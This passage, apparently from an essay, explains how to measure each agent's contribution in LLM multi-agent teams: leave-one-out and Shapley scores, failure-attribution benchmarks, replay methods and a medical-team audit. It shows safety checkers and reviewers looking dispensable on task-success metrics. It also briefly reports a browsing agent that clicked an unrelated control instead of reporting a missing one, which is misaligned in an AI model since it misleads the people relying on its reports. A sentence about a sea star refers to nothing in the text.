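Lu and colleagues deleted single agents from teams on four benchmarks, whereas the auction study removed whole models from one system and divided the credit for its accuracy among them. Lu and colleagues also tried replacing the models that the agents run on. In every team with an orchestrator, removing it hurt performance most, but replacing its model made little difference. An operator who knows only that an agent is "important" can't tell whether to protect its role, its model, or both.

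### What a score depends on

Anyone who scores an agent must choose which behaviour to measure, what to do to the agent, and which other agents to change at the same time. Lu and colleagues treat each combination of these choices as a separate question with its own answer.

The behaviour enters through a scoring function, G, which might give a run 1 for success and 0 for failure. The change might be deleting an agent or giving it another model. If S is the set of agents that undergo the change, the system's *utility* is:

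v(S) = average of G over tasks and chance variation, with the agents in S changed and the others left alone

The intact system has utility v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. Leave-one-out compares it with the system in which only agent i has changed:

leave-one-out score of i = v({i}) − v(∅)

The score is negative if the change did harm and positive if it helped. In the invented customer-service pipeline, deleting the checker lowers safe completions from 999 to 987, so the checker scores 987 − 999 = −12, or −0.012 per request.

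The Shapley value also covers the effect of changing agent i after other agents have already changed. For a team of n agents:

Shapley score of i = (1/n) × sum over every set S without i of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / (number of such sets with the same size as S)

The division gives each set size the same total weight. In a team of three agents, A, B and C, the score for A has four terms. The effect of changing A in the intact team has a weight of 1/3. The effect of changing A after only B or only C has been changed has a weight of 1/6 in each case, and the effect after both have been changed has a weight of 1/3. Leave-one-out uses only the first term, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing A after other agents have been changed.

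### The tasks and the teams

The main experiments used teams running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Lu and colleagues gave the workers on each benchmark different jobs and usually different tools.

| Benchmark | Task | Workers | How the workers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | Make an item in a text version of Minecraft | 5 | All can look up recipes, but each has its own set of other actions |
| WorkBench | Carry out office requests across five databases | 5 | Three specialists, plus two identical agents for customer records and email |
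| BrowseComp-Plus | Answer research questions from about 100,000 documents | 4 | Same tools, different instructions |
| LiveCodeBench | Solve competition programming problems | 4 | Only the Coder can write the program, and only the Tester can run it |

Each team was connected in four ways. In the *independent* pattern, every worker tries the whole task alone, and the system returns the first successful attempt. In the *decentralised* pattern, workers share their findings after each round and stop when 70% agree. In the *centralised* pattern, an orchestrator assigns the work, sends instructions and writes the final answer, and workers never see each other's messages. The *hybrid* pattern has an orchestrator and lets workers share findings. The orchestrator has no tools for the task, so it can't write a program or search a document.

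For each benchmark, the researchers used 100 tasks to score the agents and 200 different tasks to test the effects of acting on those scores. This separation matters because an agent can look dispensable on one batch of tasks by luck. They kept another 100 tasks for rewriting the agents' instructions, and they averaged results over three runs. G was task success in all these experiments, so none of the scores measures safety, though G could be a count of unsafe answers in the same formulas.

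### A necessary role and a necessary model

There are 80 deletion scores, one for each agent under each way of connecting its team. Deletion lowered success in 91% of cases, and none of the seven positive scores exceeded 0.017. The orchestrator scored between −0.16 and −0.34 in the eight teams that had one. Among workers, deleting the Coder had the largest effect, with scores of −0.62 in the independent team and −0.64 in the decentralised one. Without the Coder, no agent could edit the program, and success fell to zero.

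These are Shapley scores, and they can be much smaller than the drop in success from deleting a single agent from the full team. Suppose a team of an orchestrator and five workers succeeds on 40% of tasks as long as it has the orchestrator and at least one worker. Deleting the orchestrator from the full team lowers success by 0.40. Its Shapley score is −0.40 × 5/6 = −0.33, because in one-sixth of the possible removal orders the orchestrator is removed last, after the team has already failed. If the team also needed every worker, all six agents would share the loss equally and the orchestrator would score −0.07, although deleting it would still lower success by 0.40. An orchestrator score of −0.16 is therefore compatible with a system that hardly works without its orchestrator, and Lu and colleagues report low or zero success for combinations that lack one.

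Replacing agents had very different effects from deleting them. The researchers switched agents from GPT-5.4 to GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and kept the agents' roles, tools and connections the same. The orchestrator's scores ranged from −0.04 to +0.03. Across all agents, the median size of the effect was 0.012, compared with 0.026 for deletion, and 46% of replacements raised success.

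These teams needed an orchestrator to divide the work and assemble the answer, but a different model could do that about as well as GPT-5.4. Replacing the Coder's model, by contrast, lowered success in all four patterns, but changing models did far less damage than deleting the Coder. Intact LiveCodeBench teams solved about 64% of problems, and teams with four replaced agents still solved about 58%.

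An operator who used only the deletion scores to decide where to spend the budget for the best model might choose the orchestrator, where it would probably help little. The operator might also wrongly conclude that the orchestrator could be removed if they based that decision only on the replacement scores.

An agent's deletion score can also be a poor guide to how much improving that agent would help. Lu and colleagues had software rewrite the agents' instructions, usually replacing a short description with worked examples, procedures and checks. Deleting the Coder had greatly reduced performance, but rewriting its instructions improved performance by only 0.02 to 0.03. An agent can be indispensable and already about as good as its instructions can make it. On WorkBench, rewriting one agent's instructions raised success by 11 points when they chose the agent by testing rewritten instructions,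 but by only 4 points when they chose it by its deletion score.

### The choice of substitute

Whether an agent can be replaced depends on the substitute. In a further test on PlanCraft, where the original agents ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, Lu and colleagues tried five substitute models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Replacing one agent usually changed average success by only a few points. With three agents replaced, average success stayed close to the original level with Llama-3.1-8B but fell 5 to 6 points below it with the three Qwen3 models. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did about as well as the 8-billion-parameter one, so parameter count would have been a poor way to choose a substitute.

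The smallest substitute, Llama-3.2-3B, took almost no useful actions, and replacing an agent with it had much the same effect as deleting the agent. This suggests that deletion is similar to replacement by a model that does nothing, and that a better substitute produces results less like those of deletion. The ranking of the agents also changed with the substitute, especially among those with little effect.

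Similarly, the small effect of moving an orchestrator from GPT-5.4 to GPT-OSS-120B does not show that any cheap model will do. In teams built on other models, Lu and colleagues found that success held up for longer when they replaced the workers' models and kept the orchestrator's.

### Whether one agent carries the team

To see whether a few agents account for most of the effect, Lu and colleagues convert the scores into shares and calculate how evenly they are spread:

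evenness = −(sum of p × log p) / log n

Here p is the absolute value of an agent's score divided by the total for all n agents. The result is 0 if one agent has the whole effect and 1 if all have equal effects. For deletion on LiveCodeBench in the independent pattern it was 0.11, because nearly everything depended on the Coder. For WorkBench in the same pattern it was 0.98. The centralised teams show how much the answer depends on the change:

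| Benchmark, centralised teams | Deleting agents | Replacing their models |
|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| WorkBench | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.48 | 0.75 |

Deleting agents concentrates the effect on the orchestrator, while replacing them spreads it more evenly across the team. But a high evenness figure does not mean that every agent matters, because the calculation discards the size and sign of the total effect. A team in which each replacement changed success by a thousandth would look as even as one in which each deletion halved it. When typical effects are as small as 0.012, or about one task in a hundred, some of that evenness may be noise.

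A sample of 100 tasks is also small for measuring a seldom-used agent. The invented checker would run only about twice and score around −0.01, which is the size of a typical replacement effect in these experiments. The mix of tasks affects the scores of busier agents too. The researchers sampled WorkBench's tasks in proportion to the benchmark's office subjects, and a firm with many more calendar requests would probably find its calendar agent more important.

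A team's success rate can also be too low for deletions to show how much an agent matters. On BrowseComp-Plus, the intact independent team solved 4% of tasks, while teams whose agents communicated solved 42% to 49%. Deleting an agent could therefore lower the independent team's success rate by at most 4 percentage points, however much its best agent contributed to the few successes.

### Leave-one-out compared with Shapley values

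Lu and colleagues found that computing Shapley values took 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as leave-one-out, which tests far fewer combinations. The ratio was smallest for deletion on LiveCodeBench, where Shapley values took 358 million tokens (about $1,354) and leave-one-out took 165 million (about $625). It was largest for replacement on WorkBench, where Shapley values took 449 million tokens and leave-one-out took 38 million.

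The saving depends on whether agents are deleted or replaced. Under deletion, the extra combinations require less compute because a team with four of its six agents missing makes fewer calls. Under replacement, every role still runs, and GPT-OSS-120B tended to use more tokens than the model it replaced. On WorkBench, replacing one to three agents raised token use by 19% to 73%.

The method that takes less compute often ranked the agents similarly to the other method. The average rank correlation was 0.82 for deletion and about 0.65 for replacement. Part of that agreement is easy to achieve, since any method will detect that a programming team fails without its only programmer. Operators usually need help with the other agents. When the researchers kept the essential agent in place throughout and compared the rankings of the others, the correlation fell by 0.11 on average.

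The two methods also led to similar decisions. The researchers ranked the agents, changed them one at a time from the highest score down, and averaged success over all the stages. The leave-one-out order averaged 0.004 lower than the Shapley order, compared with a typical result of 0.38, and the largest gap was 0.040. Two more elaborate scores differed from Shapley by about 0.001: the Owen value, which groups agents before sharing credit, and the Myerson value, which follows the lines of communication. There seems to be little reason to test all the combinations when trimming a team while keeping it useful.

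That test starts with the agents whose loss looks least harmful, and it averages success over many tasks. A mistake about an agent that prevents a rare disaster would barely change that average. A small average gap is therefore good evidence about where the system can save resources, but weak evidence about which agents act as safeguards.

Deleting the single agent with the highest leave-one-out score kept or improved success in 12 of 16 settings and cut token use by up to 33%. On WorkBench, success rose by 3.5 points on average. These results are compatible with the finding that 91% of deletions do harm, because that figure covers every agent, not just the one that looked most expendable. It also comes from Shapley scores, which include deletions from teams that have already lost several agents. An agent may contribute a good deal to these smaller teams even if it adds nothing to the full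 team.

### Two checkers that catch the same errors

In WorkBench, two agents for customer records and email had the same tools and role, and adding the second brought no gain. When agents were deleted, the leave-one-out and Shapley rankings correlated at only 0.50 in the independent pattern and 0.10 in the decentralised one. Leave-one-out gave most agents scores near zero, while Shapley values also reflected their contributions to smaller teams. The correlation was 0.90 in the centralised pattern, where the orchestrator stood out under both methods.

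Suppose the invented company installs a second checker. Either checker alone would prevent the same 12 unsafe releases, and together they prevent no others. Deleting either one leaves 999 safe completions, and deleting both leaves 987. Each checker's leave-one-out score is therefore 999 − 999 = 0. The Shapley score averages the effect of deleting a checker while the other is still present, which is 0, and after the other is gone, which is −12. The average is (0 − 12) / 2 = −6, so each checker gets credit for preventing 6 unsafe releases.

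*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) lists the rules that lead to this division. Agents that contribute equally get equal credit, agents that change nothing get none, and the credits add up to the total result. Leave-one-out breaks the last rule here because it gives both agents a credit of 0, while the total result is 12.

Yet 6 is not the harm from any deletion the company could make. Deleting one checker adds no unsafe answers and deleting both adds 12. The same Shapley score can also come from very different systems:

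| How the checkers work | Unsafe answers added by deleting either one | Added by deleting both | Shapley credit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either catches all 12 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Each catches a different 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| One finds the problems and the other fixes them | 12 | 12 | 6 |

If one checker failed, the company would lose none of its protection in the first system, some of it in the second, and all of it in the third. Shapley values don't distinguish between these systems, but leave-one-out scores do when combined with a test that removes both checkers. Two agents cover for each other if removing both causes a larger loss than the sum of the losses from removing each alone, and they depend on each other if it causes a smaller one.

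Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that if agents interact, no formula can give them fixed scores that add up to the value of every possible group. In the first system, each checker alone is worth 12, so their fixed scores would have to add up to 24, but the pair is worth only 12. Ben-Gal and Tong conclude that an agent's contribution must depend on which other agents are present. Each checker would then have two figures, 12 without the other checker and 0 with it, and these are more useful to the company than the average.

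For a team of six agents, testing the removal of every single agent and every pair takes 22 versions of the system (the intact team, six with one agent removed and 15 with two removed), compared with 64 for every combination. This method finds any two agents that back each other up, but it would miss three interchangeable checkers, because one always remains.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) includes a case of this kind, in which three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points, and any one of them would earn all 14 alone. Leave-one-out gives each agent 0, and the Shapley value gives each 14/3, or about 4.7.

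Jiang and colleagues also tested the method on 50 medical questions. Three agents handled separate parts of each question without seeing each other's work, and a judging model scored the combined answer against a list of criteria. Leave-one-out rankings had a correlation of 0.575 with exact Shapley rankings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When every agent was given an identical clone, the correlation fell to 0.000. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because when an agent is removed, its clone supplies whatever it would have supplied. Every agent therefore scores zero, which leaves no ranking to compare. The test shows that the method can fail completely, but it doesn't measure how often real systems contain perfect copies.

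Partial overlap is probably more common, and one of their questions illustrates it without any clones. The three agents had Shapley values of 3, 11 and 0, and leave-one-out scores of 0, 8 and 0. These figures fit a case where the first two agents can each supply the same 6 points and the second supplies another 8 that no other agent can. Shapley divides the shared 6 points equally, giving the first agent 3 and the second 8 + 3 = 11. Leave-one-out doesn't count the shared points, so the first agent appears useless even though it could supply 6 of the 14 points by itself.

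This failure is more serious for a safety team than for someone trimming a coding team, because backups are normal in safety work. A second checker is there so that losing the first does no harm. If the backup works, leave-one-out will give both checkers the same score as an agent that does nothing.

### Deleting an agent or withholding its output

Studies also differ in what they mean by removing an agent. Lu and colleagues delete an agent and run the system again, so every remaining agent can respond to its absence. Ben-Gal and Tong use a narrower definition. They remove an agent but keep the outputs that agents working alongside it have already produced, then observe what the rest of the system does with those outputs.

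In the invented pipeline, staff could withhold the checker's contribution by taking the logged drafts that reached it and passing them on unaltered. The writer's text would be unchanged, so the 12 extra unsafe answers would be the direct effect of skipping the checks, and the checker would score −12. If staff instead deleted the checker and reran the pipeline, the planner might respond to its absence by telling the writer to be more careful. The new run might then contain only 8 extra unsafe answers, and the checker would score −8.

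Both figures would be correct. The first measures what the checker's work did in runs where everyone expected it to be there, which is usually what someone investigating an incident would want. The second estimates what would happen if the company switched the checker off. Someone planning to cut the agent needs this estimate because the other agents can adapt after the cut.

Withholding the checker's changes allows the same drafts to be compared with and without them, whereas rerunning the system introduces differences unrelated to the deletion. As Jiang and colleagues point out, each rerun can change what later agents read and therefore how they respond. Lu and colleagues set their models to choose the likeliest next word every time, yet when they repeated the PlanCraft deletions independently, the rankings of the combinations by success correlated at only 0.76 to 0.86. A single rerun is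 therefore a weak basis for deciding between two agents with similar scores.

Ben-Gal and Tong illustrate withholding with a system in which two agents each write an answer and a router picks one, choosing the first agent's 80% of the time. If someone withholds the first agent's answer, the router has to use the second agent's.

| First agent's answer | Second agent's answer | Expected success with both | Success without the first | First agent's contribution |
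|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |

The busiest agent is selected 80% of the time in every row, but its contribution ranges from strongly helpful to strongly harmful. It adds nothing when both agents' answers are right. Its contribution here is 0.8 times the difference between the two answers, so the selection share sets only the maximum size of the effect, and the direction depends on what the other agent would have delivered.

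Withholding is harder in the middle of a pipeline. Without the planner's instructions, there may be no drafts to hold fixed, and the later stages may not run. Ben-Gal and Tong offer a second rule for this case, called *retention*, which keeps the agent in place but replaces its particular output with an average over the outputs it would usually produce. This shows whether one plan was better or worse than the planner's normal standard, but not whether the system needs a planner. An agent's outputs match their own average in the long run, so its average score is zero however essential it is.

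Yang and colleagues propose but have not tested a procedure between a full rerun and withholding. It replays the logged run up to the missing agent's first turn, then lets the other agents continue while the missing one supplies nothing or a standard substitute output. Keeping the earlier turns identical removes some of the noise, and the other agents can still adapt afterward. But the earlier turns come from a run in which the missing agent was present. The invented checker runs near the end, so the replay would keep a plan made for drafts that would be checked, and the result would be close to withholding. Only a full rerun, with the planner's instructions updated, would show whether the planner becomes more careful without a checker.

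## Reading logs or asking a model instead of removing the agent

Removing each agent in turn and rerunning the team is expensive. On the research questions of BrowseComp-Plus, this cost Lu and colleagues an average of $513 for each way of connecting the team, and a safety team would need far more requests to study an agent that is rarely triggered. Researchers have therefore tried cheaper methods, such as having a model read the existing log of a failed run and identify the agent at fault, editing one message and rerunning from there, or asking a model how the team would have done without an agent. These methods can help find mistakes, but they are poorly suited to finding safeguards, because when a safeguard works, there is no failure to investigate.

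### Naming a culprit from the log

Who&When, the standard test of this skill, appeared in 2025 and contains 184 logs of failed runs. Of these, 126 come from teams assembled by software and average 8.7 steps, while the other 58 come from a team designed by people and average 51.6 steps. Annotators read each log and marked the responsible agent and the *decisive error*, the earliest step where replacing the wrong action with a correct one would have led to success. The labels are therefore informed opinions about what would have happened, not results of reruns.

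Early models did badly at matching the annotators' answers. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the original accuracy at naming the exact step as 25.5% for the software-assembled teams and 8.8% for the hand-built one. Always naming the last step would have scored 12% on the hand-built team's logs. The prompt was part of the problem. In *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), numbering the steps and adding a reminder of the annotators' guidance raised GPT-4o's accuracy on these logs from 6% to 24%.

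Results have improved considerably since. The table takes the best figures from two comparisons, one in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) and the other in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026). LongRCA is a newer collection of much longer failed runs. No single method has all the best results.

| Failed runs | Logs | Average steps | Best at naming the agent | Best at naming the exact step |
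|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, software-assembled teams | 126 | 8.7 | 71% | 55% |
| Who&When, hand-built team | 58 | 51.6 | 72% | 36% |
| LongRCA | 1,140 | 156.0 | 54% | 24% |

The 72% figure is doubtful. It comes from the published results of a method called CHIEF, and both groups got between 52% and 57% when they reran that method with other models.

Bakish and colleagues have one model turn the log into a graph that links each piece of work to the earlier work it reused. Another model follows the links backwards from the failure and checks the original text before moving the blame to an earlier step. With Claude Opus 5, this method found the exact step at fault in 55.2% of the short logs, compared with 46.4% when the same model read the raw log. They also report that 84% of the answers fell within three steps of the right one, but this is a loose test because a seven-step window covers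 most of a log that averages fewer than nine steps.

Luo and colleagues select the steps connected to the final result by handoffs or repeated content, then ask a model to choose among them in a single call. Their best run, which had the correct answer to each task, found the exact step that caused the failure in 86 of the 184 Who&When logs. Bakish and colleagues' system found it in 86 of 183 without the answers, which is closer to the situation of someone investigating a new failure. Both systems identified the responsible agent in about 70% of logs.

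Reading logs takes far fewer tokens than removing agents. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, Luo and colleagues' method used about 10,700 tokens per log. Lu and colleagues used an average of 21.5 million tokens to delete each PlanCraft agent in turn, enough to diagnose about 2,000 failures with Luo and colleagues' method.

### Failures without a single culprit

Some of the remaining errors may lie in the labels. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the hand-built team's logs and judged the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the team had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In five, the fault lay between two agents. For instance, an orchestrator told the web-browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and instead of reporting this, the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the marked step. (Some logs had more than one of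 these problems.)

GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the 14 uncertain ones. The samples are small, and the review followed a comparison of the labels with models' answers, which could have influenced it. But *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that failures often have several plausible explanations, and that earlier evidence of models struggling reflects the benchmarks' limitations more than the models' own. If two agents share the blame for a failure, even a better reader of the logs can't correctly blame only one.

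Planting the error removes doubt about which agent made it. *Who&When Pro* (2026), a larger benchmark, replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen point and then inserts a mistake. It keeps the result only if the run now fails, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, and contains 12,326 failed runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes the task of finding the mistake as nearly saturated on the single-agent runs, meaning models have little room to improve, and uses the multi-agent runs instead. Models can evidently find the mistake when a run has exactly one mistake and one agent.

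Many failures contain no such mistake. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs in which a single agent served a simulated customer, and looked for an action that had made the customer's goal unreachable. They found one in only 66 runs, or 11%. In the others, the agent had stopped while the goal was still reachable. Labelling these failures requires a convention, and Naagarajan and Streif mark the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. On three of their five sets of labelled runs, always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time and beat every method they tested.

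A safeguard can also fail by not running. Suppose the rule that triggers the invented checker misses a hazardous request, and the writer's unsafe draft goes out. The log would contain no step by the checker, so a reader would probably blame the writer, although a small change to the rule might have prevented the harm.

### Editing a message and running again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, raise a more general objection to relying on reading logs alone. A finished log doesn't show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They want investigators to change the suspected cause, leave everything else as it was, and let the run continue.

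Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, does roughly this in four stages:

1. A model splits the log into *trials*, each of which starts with a new plan.
2. For each trial, the model names a suspected agent and step and gives a reason.
3. The model turns the suspicion into an edit, either to the orchestrator's plan or to its instructions to another agent.
4. The system restores its state just before the suspected step, applies the edit and carries on. It does this three times for each edit.

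A hypothesis counts as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed. If fewer succeed but the agents followed the edit in at least two runs, the hypothesis is partly confirmed if those runs got measurably further than the original, and refuted if they did not. All other results are inconclusive.

| Failed tasks | Edits tested | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
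|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks used in Who&When (AssistantBench) | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| General questions used in Who&When (GAIA) | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| Easier GAIA questions | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

On a set of school maths problems, with a different team of agents, 49% of reruns succeeded. Two methods that had a model criticise the final answer and try again repaired none of the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When. DoVer repaired more, but it also had about 12 reruns per task.

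The refutations are perhaps the most useful part, because reading the logs can't supply them. In one case, the model attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a data file, which the agent had already opened. After an edit instructing it to open the file, the agent did so, and the run failed again.

Inconclusive results usually mean that the agents didn't carry out the edit. One edit told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent could only scroll one screen at a time. After Ma and colleagues gave it a tool for this and improved its handling of PDFs, DoVer could solve three tasks that had been inconclusive. The original result was therefore not evidence against the hypothesis.

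A successful edit does not prove that the edited agent caused the failure. Agents vary from run to run, and a team that failed once may succeed on a second attempt with no edit. Rerunning from the same point with the messages unchanged would show how often that happens. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same failure. In the invented pipeline, a warning from the planner, a better instruction to the writer or an extra rule for the checker might each have prevented the one unsafe answer. Each edit, tested alone, would seem to show that a different agent was the cause.

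The method also needs more than a log. Ma and colleagues could not use the published Who&When logs because the messages alone were not enough to restore the agent team's state, so they reran the tasks with checkpoints and collected new failures. Adding the checkpoints took considerable engineering work. The researchers did not test safety-critical settings.

Even a checkpoint may not save everything that affects a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested restored snapshots of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model added variation. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 saved states when tools failed 5% of the time and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not recorded the position in the random number sequence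 that decided which calls failed, and saving that position removed the differences. These differences never changed the final score, so a similar flaw would not necessarily alter DoVer's success rates, but it could mislead an investigator who compared two runs step by step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that DoVer, like the other systems they examined, reports no measurement of how closely its restored runs match the originals.

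### Asking a model what would have happened

The substitute for removal that takes the least compute is what Lu and colleagues call *introspective removal*. Without rerunning the task, a judging model estimates whether the team would still have succeeded with certain agents missing. Lu and colleagues compared these estimates with real deletions for every combination of agents on their four benchmarks.

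On PlanCraft, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, while a coin toss would be wrong in half. In most of the errors, the judge predicted success but the real team failed. A stronger judge did not help, as GPT-5.4 overestimated success more than the smaller GPT-5-mini did. Giving the judge a detailed scoring guide or having it criticise its own answer did not consistently help either. Taking the majority of three judgements improved the ranking of combinations in three of the four ways of connecting the team, but it tripled the cost and did not make the predicted success rates more accurate.

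The rankings were often more accurate than the rates. This table shows the correlation between GPT-5-mini's ranking of the combinations and their real ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Benchmark | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.74 | −0.08 |
| WorkBench | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | −0.74 | 0.76 | 0.36 | −0.27 |
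| LiveCodeBench | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

In 11 of these 16 settings, the predicted success rates were less accurate than guessing the average every time. Both findings can be true. If three versions of a team succeed on 10%, 12% and 14% of tasks and the judge predicts 55%, 57% and 59%, it ranks them correctly even though every prediction is 45 percentage points too high.

An error of this kind cancels out when staff compare two predictions, but it badly misleads them when they compare a prediction with a measurement. If the intact team is the 14% version and deleting an agent actually lowers success to 10%, the judge's 55% would make the deletion look like a gain of 41 points.

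In practice, the judge's errors varied between agents. Its median agent score was 0.048, nearly twice the 0.026 from real deletions, and it exaggerated the importance of orchestrators in particular. In the centralised BrowseComp-Plus team, the judge gave the orchestrator nearly all the credit, so the evenness of the scores was only 0.16, compared with 0.63 for real deletions.

The judge did best where an agent's importance was obvious from the team's design. In the independent programming team, it predicted success rates of 0% to 10% for combinations without the indispensable Coder and 60% to 80% for those with it, close to the real results. Once the agents could communicate, it predicted much higher success rates for teams without a Coder, although those teams still solved nothing. The higher predictions may reflect an assumption that the other agents would do the Coder's work.

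Scoring each PlanCraft agent by leave-one-out cost an average of $0.81 with the judge and $57.18 with real deletion. For every combination of agents, the figures were $6.70 and $264.47. At that price, it is reasonable to use a judge to identify the roles a team can't run without. Using one to decide whether a safeguard is dispensable is much riskier, because a judge biased toward predicting success will underestimate the harm of removing it. The effect of removing it may also be smaller than the judge's error rate. Deleting the invented checker changes the outcome of 12 requests in 1,000, and a judge that was wrong about only 2% of requests would make 20 mistakes in the same 1,000.

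### Blame for one failure and contribution across many runs

Blame and contribution would still differ even with better log readers and more faithful replays, because they are measured against different baselines. Blame, under the definition of a decisive error, is how far an agent's actions fell short of what it should have done. Contribution is how much worse the system would do without the agent, which a removal test measures by comparing the system with and without it.

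In the invented pipeline, 13 of the 1,000 requests would end in unsafe answers if nobody checked them. Suppose that whenever the checker misses one, an investigator blames the checker:

| Agent | Unsafe answers prevented | Unsafe answers blamed on it |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect checker | 13 | 0 |
| The present checker | 12 | 1 |
| A weak checker | 6 | 7 |
| An agent that adds a greeting | 0 | 0 |

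The perfect checker and the greeting agent have identical records of blame. The present checker looks worse than the greeting agent, even though it kept 12 other answers safe. A tally of blame would be useful for deciding which agent to improve, but it could easily mislead someone deciding which agent to keep.

Replaying the failure doesn't help either. The intact system releases one unsafe answer, and if staff rerun that request without the checker, the answer will presumably still be unsafe, so the checker's measured contribution will be zero. Its 12 successes are all among the 999 requests that ended well, and nobody runs a failure-diagnosis tool on those.

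A team should look for its safeguards in those successful runs. If the logs keep each draft from before and after the checker, staff can judge both versions for the 20 requests that triggered it and count how many went from unsafe to safe. This would find the 12 without a rerun. Like withholding the checker's output, this method misses any effect that the checker's presence has on the other agents. It would also credit the checker with catching an error that a later agent would have caught anyway.

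Planting errors is another cheap test. Who&When Pro discards a planted mistake if the run still succeeds, which suits a collection of failures. Some of the discarded mistakes will have been harmless, but a later agent must have noticed and corrected others, and a safety team would want to keep those runs. Staff could insert an unsafe draft into a few hundred successful runs and record which agent, if any, stopped it. They could then test a seldom-called checker as often as their budget allowed. To convert the result into unsafe answers prevented per 1,000 requests, they would also need to know how often such drafts arise in real use.

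## A medical team audited for accuracy and for ethics

Lu and colleagues measured only task success in their four benchmark experiments. In a separate audit, they scored the agents of a medical team on exam questions and again on ethics questions. The ethics score depended most on the agent that had seemed most expendable on the exam. They also found that token usage was a worse guide to which agents to remove than measured scores were.

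### How a case passes through the team

MDTeamGPT is a system of agents modelled on the meetings at which hospital doctors from several specialties discuss a patient. *MDTeamGPT* (2025) introduced it, and Lu and colleagues describe the version they audited. A case goes through six stages:

1. A primary care doctor, the triage agent, reads the patient's symptoms and history and assigns the case to suitable specialists.
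2. The specialists, such as a paediatrician and a radiologist, each propose a diagnosis and treatment.
3. A lead physician summarises the proposals and sorts them by whether they agree, conflict, stand apart or can be combined. The specialists see the summaries of earlier rounds when they discuss the case again.
4. The discussion ends when the specialists agree. If they still disagree after six rounds, the majority decides.
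5. A safety and ethics reviewer checks the result and takes out harmful or unethical advice.
6. A reasoning reviewer files the doctors' reasoning in one of two stores, depending on whether the answer was correct. In later cases, the system adds the five most similar stored cases to the agents' prompts.

*MDTeamGPT* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the system, explains that the lead physician's summaries keep long discussions from overloading the models with text. It presents the two stores as a way for the team to learn from both successes and mistakes.

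The safety reviewer makes one call per case, while three specialists who discuss a case for two rounds make six between them. The reviewer therefore ranks low in a call count, but it runs on every case, unlike the invented checker, which runs on 2% of requests.

Chen and colleagues report that, in their own tests, their system performed better at diagnosis than earlier systems and was more stable on complex cases. Those results do not show whether the safety reviewer makes the team's advice safer.

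### Scores on the exam and on ethics

Lu and colleagues ran the whole team on GPT-5-mini, then switched one role at a time to Qwen 3.5 27B, a model with downloadable weights. They treated the specialists as a single role. They tested accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They tested ethics on 200 questions from MedEthicsQA, half multiple-choice and half open-ended. A language model marked each open-ended answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer.

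| Role given the new model | Change in accuracy | Change in ethics score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and ethics reviewer | −0.010 | −0.08 |
| Specialists | Small fall | +0.06 |

Both replacements slightly lowered accuracy, but one lowered the ethics score by 8 points and the other raised it by 6. An operator with only the accuracy results could not have predicted even whether the ethics score would rise or fall.

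The accuracy results would also have led that operator to replace the wrong agent. In an earlier version of their paper, Lu and colleagues ranked the safety reviewer as the least important role on MedQA and the most important on MedEthicsQA. Replacing the lowest-ranked role on MedQA, presumably the safety reviewer, lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 92.3% and cut the use of GPT-5-mini by about a quarter. The replacement looks worthwhile on MedQA alone, but with it the team answers about 16 fewer of the 200 ethics questions correctly.

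An exam can miss a reviewer's work. MedQA marks only the chosen option, so the score stays the same if the reviewer deletes a dangerous suggestion from the explanation but leaves the choice alone. Many exam questions may also give the reviewer nothing to correct. A low accuracy score for a safety agent is therefore weak evidence of whether it does its job.

Replacing the specialists' model moved the measures of accuracy and ethics in opposite directions, though accuracy fell only slightly. Removing the sea star at Mukkaw Bay probably did the same to the two counts of species.

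### Changing several roles at once

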